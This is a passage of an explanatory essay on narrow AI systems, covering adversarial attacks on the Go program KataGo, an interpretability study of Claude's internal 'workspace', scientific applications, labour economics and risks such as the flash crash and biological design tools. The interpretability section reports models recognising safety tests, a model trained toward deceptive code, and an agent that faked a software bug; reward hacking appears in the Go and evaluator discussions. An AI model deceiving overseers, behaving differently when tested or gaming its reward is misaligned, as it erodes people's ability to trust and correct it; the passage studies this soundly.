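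Jagged capability supports Kelly's description but not his whole conclusion. A system that beats people at every ability is more capable than they are, however many abilities there are. Beating people at all of them is harder when there are more, but a machine that beat people at 95 out of 100 abilities would matter enormously even if Kelly were right about the other five.

Later evidence counts against some of Kelly's other claims. He said a general-purpose system can't outperform specialised ones. This is still true in chess, but GPT-4 beat the specialised BloombergGPT at most of the financial tasks on which both were tested. He also found no evidence that AI's abilities, as opposed to the resources put into them, were growing exponentially. METR has since found that the length of software task AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially, though Kelly could reply that this measures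 only one dimension of ability.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A system can also be uneven within one task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it.

The researchers trained an attacking program much as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero, but its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't read the network's weights. It trained only on its own side of each game so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

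The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that blocked this trick, and trained another attacker. The new one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the whole ring. It also worked against KataGo without the added rule:

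| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations a move, the Go program KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour to choose a move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet an attacking program that loses to amateurs can beat KataGo by capturing a ring of its stones. In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

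One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the later experiments. These rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. They also have an enormous number of variants, depending on the ring's size, the state of the group inside it and how many empty points each side has left. KataGo doesn't generalize well enough from ordinary fights between groups to handle these rings.

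Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of defence. Every defended program could beat the attackers it had trained against, or very similar ones, so the researchers trained new attackers.

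| Defence | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions, to December 2023 | 91% (a new trick) | 512 simulations |
| | 65% (ring) | 4,096 |
| The same, with more positions, to May 2024 | 56% (ring) | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% (ring) | 512 |
| | 42% (another ring attack) | 65,536 |
| A transformer instead of the usual image-style network | 78% (ring) | 65,536 |

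The new trick in the first row leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. Wu's best guess is that KataGo has learned to treat this arrangement of stones as safe because it is almost always harmless in ordinary games.

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But none of the defended programs was as reliable as a person, who can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses.

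The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the attackers practised against a program that never learned from its defeats. Nobody can stop a Go professional from learning while playing thousands of games against him to find a mistake he always repeats. Still, most AI systems have fixed weights when people use them, so they are exposed to this kind of attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

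### How foreign their thinking is

KataGo's failures look strange to people, and so do some AI successes. In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's network, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Its search rated the move highly anyway, and AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game Lee played a move that the network rated about as unlikely, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost.

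Kelly calls AI "alien intelligence" and thinks its main value lies in thinking differently from people. But people can learn at least some of the concepts these systems use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero, some of which appear to go beyond existing human knowledge. After seeing positions that illustrated these concepts, all four top grandmasters in the study got better at solving positions of that kind. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and the study couldn't show whether AlphaZero has other concepts that the method missed or that no person could learn.

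*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a theoretical reason to expect some similarity between AI systems and human experts. It argues that experts learn to notice the smallest set of cues they need to decide what to do, so a machine trained on the same task should learn to use much the same cues. KataGo, a Go program, is a partial counterexample. It far surpassed human experts without properly learning to recognise a ring of stones, which amateurs see easily.

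In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared how different neural networks represent the same data. One way to do this is to show two networks the same pictures and list, for each picture, the ten others that each network represents most similarly. If the lists share four pictures on average, the networks' similarity is 0.4. They found that image networks that performed better were also more alike. Larger language models that were given captions also more closely resembled image networks that were given the matching pictures. But the similarity between language and image models reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Networks trained on material from the same internet might also converge even if there were other good ways to represent the world.

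Comparisons with the brain have a similar problem, because a model can predict brain activity without doing what the brain does. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) used the internal activity of 43 language models processing sentences to predict the brain activity of people given the same sentences. In some of the data, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that was predictable. Models that were better at guessing the next word usually matched the brain better. But Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found that much simpler information, such as a sentence's length and a word's position in it, could account for a good deal of this success.

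### A workspace inside a language model

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a model's internal activity and observing the effects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to test an idea from neuroscience called global workspace theory. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens automatically in specialised circuits, and we become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that many circuits can use.

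People can usually describe what they are conscious of, so the researchers looked for concepts that the model was ready to put into words. For each layer of the network, they calculated

**J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity in this layer)**

The method measures how a small change in one layer would affect the network's final activity, and therefore the words it writes now or later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find what a pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to write. This gave them a direction in the network's activity for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. They call the combinations of a few such directions the "J-space". The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

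In one experiment, researchers swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it wrote "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The swap changed what the model could report and reason about without affecting a skill it performed automatically. The full test used only eight passages, though the pattern was very consistent.

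Other results resemble human thought. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space, although it wrote neither. Telling it to ignore a concept made that concept more active than not mentioning it at all, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space concepts, the model could still judge the tone of a text and answer simple factual questions, but its accuracy on problems that required several silent steps fell to almost zero.

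Nobody designed this workspace. It emerged in training, and Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, suggest that brains and machines may converge on the same solution to the problem of flexible thought. This counts against Kelly's view that only something like living brain tissue can support very human-like thinking. They also list large differences:

| | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
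|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Three or four items | About 25 active concepts, but perhaps only six coherent ideas |
| What keeps it active | Feedback loops between brain regions | One pass through the layers, repeated for each new token |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Directions shared with the rest of the network's activity |
| Lasting memory of events | Yes | None after the conversation ends |
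| Body | Yes | None |

Information seems to enter the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues found some signs of this in Claude, but it is unclear how closely they match what happens in the brain.

Anthropic and the commentators, Dehaene and Naccache, all have some stake in the result. Anthropic studied its own model and, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, invited the commentary. Dehaene and Naccache were assessing evidence for their own theory. The experiments are specific enough for others to repeat on open models, which would be a better check than another commentary. They concern only what information the model can use, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

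### Whether a system has goals

A narrow AI that works unlike a brain may or may not pursue goals. In a practical sense, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions for their effects and looks for another route when something blocks the first. AlphaZero does this within a game, because its search finds a new way to win when the opponent stops the old one. Its goal is limited to the game, since its network doesn't represent the computer it runs on or the people who could switch it off. AlphaFold is also narrow and unlike a brain, but it doesn't pursue goals in this sense. It only predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Bostrom warned that copying the brain's learning methods wouldn't settle which goals a system has.

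A language model's behavior depends heavily on how people set it up. The same model can answer a single question or run in a loop, where a program carries out each action the model proposes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one until the task is done. A developer can therefore turn a model into an agent without retraining it, and such agents have already caused serious incidents.

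Developers can't fully predict what a system will aim for from what they rewarded. Wang and colleagues rewarded their first attacker for winning at Go, and it learned to win by making KataGo pass. Someone watching only the win rate wouldn't have guessed this method. A system with more options can satisfy its reward in more ways that its developers didn't foresee.

Looking inside a model may help. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to write malicious code and found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in its J-space. During some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, the model sometimes behaved worse, so good behaviour in a test can be misleading.

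They also changed such tendencies by training a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to give honest reflections if someone interrupted its work and asked for them. Its average dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test where an agent had faked a software bug, even though nobody interrupted it during testing. Suppressing the ethical concepts that training had added to its J-space raised the score back to 0.22. The method for reading the J-space detects only concepts that match a single token, so it could miss an aim that a model has.

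## What they could be used for

AI can do valuable work without goals of its own or a human range of abilities. Biologists already routinely use AlphaFold's predictions, and newer systems forecast the weather, design viruses and medicines, improve computer programs and steady scientific instruments. People still do much of the work in all these cases, choosing the problem, deciding how to score an answer and running the experiments that show whether it is right.

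### Weather forecasting

Traditional weather forecasts come from computer models that divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve physics equations at every point. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best such models. In February 2025 it also began issuing forecasts from a neural network called AIFS.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, and outputs the state six hours from now. It then feeds that output back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. AIFS learned from reconstructions of the world's weather since 1979. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one GPU, and ECMWF (2025) says that making a forecast this way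 takes about a thousandth of the energy.

Weather forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the errors of its AI model, AIFS, are 5–15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, and its rain forecasts stay useful for up to a day longer. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics model, so ECMWF still relies on the physics model for fine detail.

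AIFS isn't always more accurate than the physics model. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared both models' forecasts of wind near the ground with measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations. The physics model was clearly more accurate at every forecast range, although the gap shrank after they corrected both models' systematic errors.

Researchers also disagree about how well AI predicts extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites one study in which AI was worse at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and another in which it was slightly better at predicting the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, blame many of the bad results on an unfair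 comparison. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or a record-breaking 42°C. A network trained to minimise its squared error should forecast the average, 39°C. A single run of a physics model will show one temperature or the other, and it will look better than the network if it shows 42°C and the record is broken.

A fairer test compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible weather. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022.

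| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the set | Improvement in predicting whether a record would fall, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics model | 39–45% | – |
| The same, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

Correcting the physics model made it miss fewer records, but the AI models still gave better probabilities. The result covers only one year and one kind of extreme.

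WeatherNext 2 comes from Google, whose models also forecast hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. In the US National Hurricane Center's review of the 2025 season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead. It was about as good as the official forecasts at predicting storms' strength. (Cangialosi and Martinez also contributed to DeepMind's paper, so the review isn't fully independent.)

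Forecasters now trust DeepMind's hurricane model enough to act on it. In October 2026, the National Hurricane Center based its early forecasts of Hurricane Isaias largely on the model, while many physics models predicted a weaker storm on a different track, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias struck the southeastern United States as a major storm. But the center's Dan Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists still decide which models to believe, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

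These systems also depend on a physics model for their starting point. Satellites, balloons and weather stations measure only part of the atmosphere, and ECMWF uses its physics model to fill in the rest. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF changed how it filled in these gaps, AIFS's temperature errors rose by up to 20% until staff trained the network on the new data. Engineers also had to stop an earlier version from predicting negative rainfall.

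Better measurements of the present weather may now improve forecasts more than a better neural network would. Cangialosi and colleagues report that official hurricane forecasts are more accurate when storms threaten the US coast, probably because aircraft fly into those storms and collect extra data.

### Designing proteins, viruses and drugs

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, but a protein designer needs to find a sequence that will do a particular job. *De novo protein design* describes a common method that uses three networks. RFdiffusion generates a shape, ProteinMPNN chooses amino acids that should fold into it, and AlphaFold2 predicts whether they will. Designers used to rely on many rounds of laboratory mutation and selection to turn a crude design into a useful protein. The networks produce better candidates, which need less of this work.

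A whole genome is harder to design because its genes have to work together. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues set out to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used models that had learned to predict DNA much as a language model predicts text. The models generated complete genomes, and the researchers made the DNA and tested it in bacteria.

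Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. An early version of the paper reported about 300 designs, so roughly one in twenty worked. One virus packaged its DNA with a protein from a distant relative, and electron microscopy confirmed that the protein fitted into the virus's shell. People would have had trouble predicting that this swap would work.

The researchers, not the models, chose the project. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* explains that they picked ΦX174, a small and very well-studied virus, as the template partly because they could easily see how new the designs were. They also wanted a virus that can't infect people, since the same methods could be misused. ΦX174 has only 11 genes, while even a simple bacterium has hundreds.

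Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used one AI system to find a protein to target and another to design a molecule that blocks that protein. Its *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) says that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months.

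In a 12-week trial, patients on the highest daily dose of rentosertib could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026). Patients on a placebo lost about 20 millilitres. The result is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety.

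A larger trial began treating patients in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it will follow 320 people for a year, and that its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial began if all goes well. AI may have shortened the search for the molecule, but patients still have to take the drug long enough for researchers to see whether it helps.

### Searching for better programs

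AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, avoids slow experiments by working on problems whose solutions a computer can check. It combines general-purpose language models with a narrow search. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and another program, the evaluator, that scores each attempt.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. A language model changes some of the better programs found so far. The computer runs the new versions, the evaluator scores them, and the best go into the next round. The search also keeps programs that differ in features such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Otherwise the search could end up with near-copies of one idea and miss a better one.

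AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which neural networks do constantly. The obvious way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to the blocks of a large matrix. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it needs

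**48⁵ ≈ 255 million multiplications, compared with 49⁵ ≈ 282 million**

which is about 10% fewer. This doesn't make a real computer 10% faster, because programs also spend time on additions and on moving data.

DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design as another use of AlphaEvolve. Google measured these gains itself, but other developers can reproduce the general approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

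The evaluator is often the hardest part to get right. If a company's evaluator for delivery routes measures distance but doesn't check that the van makes every stop, the search will soon find a shorter route that skips customers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out constraints they hadn't thought to state and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is also little help where nobody can write a fast, reliable evaluator, as with a drug's effect on patients.

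### Steadying a gravitational-wave detector

LIGO detects gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes, by measuring the distance between mirrors with lasers. Even a strong wave moves a mirror by only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Tides and ground vibrations move the mirrors about ten trillion times as far, so a controller constantly pushes them back into line. But the controller also reacts to errors in its sensors, which shakes the mirrors and hides waves at 10–30 cycles a second. Pushing more gently reduces this noise but may let the mirrors drift.

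Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural network to make this trade-off better. The network takes in sensor readings of the mirrors' angle and outputs the force to apply. People wrote the reward, which combines three scores between 0 and 1: one for keeping the mirrors aligned, one for not shaking them in the important frequency range, and one for avoiding noise at higher frequencies. The program multiplies the scores, so the network can't make up for one bad result with two good ones. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.1, while three scores of 0.9 give 0.73.

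The network practised in a simulator that the researchers had built from measurements of LIGO. They varied the simulated conditions so that it wouldn't depend on one set, checked its behaviour and then connected it to the real detector in Louisiana. It cut the controller's noise between 10 and 30 cycles a second by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of that range. Conventional controllers did about as well in simulation, but Buchli and colleagues considered them too unstable and aggressive to use on the real detector.

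The network controlled only one of the hundreds of motions that LIGO has to stabilise. Buchli and colleagues say it ran on the detector for well over an hour in total, which is short for an instrument that runs for months at a time. LIGO calls the method a proof of concept. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) estimates that using it for all the mirror controls could reveal hundreds more gravitational-wave events a year. Extending it to those controls would require accurate simulators for them and long tests on an instrument that astronomers also want to use.

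### Whether narrow systems could transform an economy

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on the AI's effect rather than on how general it is. One of his examples was AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that caused such a change. Another was AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. A machine doesn't need to be general to have effects on this scale. The steam engine helped bring about the industrial revolution, though many other inventions were also needed.

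Faster work on one step has a limited effect if the other steps stay slow. If a step takes up a share s of a project's time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

**1 / (1 − s + s/k)**

| Share of the project's time | Step made 10 times as fast | Step made instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

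If finding a molecule takes half the time of developing a drug, even an AI that found one instantly could only double the speed of development. But this calculation leaves out the molecule's quality. A better molecule might be more likely to succeed in trials, which could matter more than finding it sooner.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used similar reasoning for the whole economy in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks, by value, over ten years and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7%, which is far from transformative. But he based his estimate on early language models, and AI has improved a great deal since then. He also left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up science, as in Karnofsky's first example.

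Many narrow systems together could still transform an economy. The neural networks that forecast weather and steady mirrors use closely related methods, so success in one field makes it easier to try another. The main obstacle is that each new system needs experts to choose a problem, collect data or build a simulator, and write a score that measures the right thing. General-purpose models may be able to take over much of that preparation, setting up narrow systems that then do the specialised work.

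### The Turing Trap

Even a large increase in production could leave many people worse off. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that whether it does depends on the kind of AI developers build. AI that imitates people tends to replace them, while AI that does things they can't do tends to make their work more valuable, because people are still needed for the rest of the job.

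Suppose a worker and a machine together produce goods worth $100 an hour. If the machine could produce $80 worth by itself, the worker adds only $20, and an employer has no reason to pay more than that. If the machine is useless without the worker, a worker with scarce skills could bargain for much more. Brynjolfsson thinks that as machines replace people, workers lose political power as well as wages. He calls this a trap because workers with less power find it harder to change the policies that put them in this position.

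He also thinks imitation limits how much society can gain. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed then, people would have had plenty of pottery and free time but no vaccines or aircraft. Yet developers often try to imitate people because human performance is an obvious target. Companies find it easier to replace a worker than to redesign a whole process, and the US tax system favours investment in machines over wages.

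Some employment data support his theory. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at their employers. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment held up where they mostly used it to help them do tasks themselves.

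The Turing Trap predicts this pattern, but it could have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The pattern remained when the researchers left those companies out, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

A Danish study found much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. An average for all workers could miss losses among people looking for their first job, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Neither study measured bargaining power directly.

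The main difficulty for Brynjolfsson's theory is that the same system can replace some workers and help others. His own study with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of about 5,000 customer-support agents is an example. An AI assistant trained on past conversations suggested what to write, and the agents solved about 15% more problems an hour. Inexperienced agents gained about twice as much, partly because the assistant passed on the habits of the best ones. The system imitated people but made them more productive. The payroll study later found a decline among young workers in customer service, among other occupations.

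The effect on jobs then depends partly on demand. If ten agents each solve 100 problems a day and AI raises this to 115, the company needs only 8.7 agents to solve the same 1,000 problems. If better service brings in 20% more customers, it needs 10.4.

An AI system's effect on workers depends mainly on whether it leaves part of the job that an employer still needs a person to do, and less on whether it works like a brain. Waymo's software is narrow and drives by methods very different from a person's, but it replaces the driver of a taxi. DeepMind's hurricane model is just as unlike a brain, but so far the National Hurricane Center's specialists use it to make better forecasts.

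## What dangers they bring

Even a system that does only one job can cause serious harm if people misuse it or rely on it where it fails. Other dangers arise only when a system can handle many kinds of task and act on its own. A system that resembles a person can also deceive people more easily, and a close enough copy of a brain might be able to suffer.

### Fast systems that react to each other

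In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every trade in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

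This rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 4,500. If fast trading programs buy those contracts and pass them back and forth until the total reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000 in the next minute, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. Something like this happened in 2010. According to the regulators' joint report, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

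By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The E-mini's price soon began to recover, but the fall had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

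Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved much as they had over the three previous days. The accounts that normally buy and resell within a day never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at one of the regulators, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and noted that bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over fake sell orders he had placed that day, though economists disagree about how much those orders mattered.

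The crash didn't require any program to malfunction, so testing each one separately wouldn't have revealed the danger. More capable programs might not prevent a crash either, since programs trained on the same data may all sell at once.

### Weapons and surveillance

Two armies with automated weapons have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can pause trading and cancel bad trades afterwards. If each side's software treats the other's defensive moves as preparation for an attack, they could escalate before any commander understands why. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause suffering on a large scale, lists nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring among its scenarios. It rates war involving advanced AI as high in severity and moderate in plausibility.

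People have prevented at least one disaster of this kind. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet early-warning system to report five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A narrow system could process the satellite data faster than Petrov, but it would treat the small number of missiles as a reason for doubt only if a designer had thought to include that check.

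An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks a target without a human decision. It needs to navigate and recognise targets, but it doesn't need general intelligence. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that way. Such weapons could make it easier for a government to use force against its own population, because it would depend less on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders.

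Surveillance also used to need many people to cooperate. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 full-time staff to watch a population of 16 million, and software could now do much of that work. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang in western China and found that the system behind it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity.

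Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it scans everyone. Suppose cameras scan a million people, ten of whom are wanted. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. The police get nine correct matches and about 100 false ones, so roughly 92% of the people flagged are innocent. A careful police force would treat each match as a lead to check, but a repressive government might not care how many of the matches are wrong.

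### Biological design tools

The methods used to design useful proteins and viruses could also help someone design harmful ones. In a 2025 assessment, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that AI tools could help design simple molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. King and colleagues announced their working bacteriophages later that year. They adapted a known virus, so their work doesn't overturn the conclusion, but the conclusion may not hold for long.

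The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to their general-purpose models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards.

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that specialised design tools and language models create different risks. A design tool mainly extends what experts can do, because a novice wouldn't know what to ask for or what to do with the answer. A language model can explain things to a novice, so it could increase the number of people able to cause harm. Either way, anyone who wanted to turn a design into a weapon would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

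### Whether catastrophic AI could come before AGI

*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) argues that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before AGI exists. Turchin defines "Dangerous AI" by its possible effects, so it could be a general agent, a narrow tool that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or a government that relies on AI. He estimates about a 10% chance that it will arrive before 2030. He thinks planners should use such an early date instead of the median, just as an engineer needs to know when a bridge might first collapse.

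His definition is reasonable. A machine that told anyone who asked how to make a nuclear weapon from common parts would be extremely dangerous, even if it had no aims of its own.

Turchin then treats killing everyone as a problem to solve, and argues that new technology keeps making it easier while AI keeps getting better at solving problems. He thinks AI will eventually be good enough to solve it, and that this may happen below the level of AGI. But he has no measure of either trend, so he can't show where that point is. Treating a catastrophe as a computation also leaves out the physical work of causing one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. New technology can also improve defences, such as vaccines, and killing a great many people is much easier than killing everyone.

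He also argues that if powerful AI is widely available, somebody will eventually use it in every possible way. Suppose n groups have access to a dangerous tool and each has a chance p of using it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The table assumes that p is one in 100,000.

| Groups with access | Chance of use within a year | Chance within ten years |
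|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The danger therefore depends heavily on how many groups have access. Turchin accepts that a capability doesn't have to lead to a catastrophe, and points out that nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. But only about nine states have nuclear weapons, so their record is weak evidence about a tool that anyone could download.

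Even if dangerous narrow AI is possible before AGI, the catastrophe may not happen before AGI arrives. If 1,000 groups have the tool for two years before AGI, the chance of catastrophe in that time is only about 2% under the table's assumptions. Turchin expected narrow tools for making weapons to arrive about five years before AI that could improve itself without help. Over five years, the chance would be about 5%.

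His date also relies on some weak evidence, including curves of historical progress that reach infinity around 2030. In his 2021 update, he acknowledged that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had already failed. The argument shows that a lack of AGI doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't support a particular probability.

Turchin's argument about government AI depends less on a technical breakthrough, because a state's AI can use the cameras and weapons the state already has. It doesn't have to guess what people are doing or invent a way to hurt them. He worries that humans could gradually lose control of a system that combines military planning, economic planning and surveillance.

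### The attack on Hugging Face

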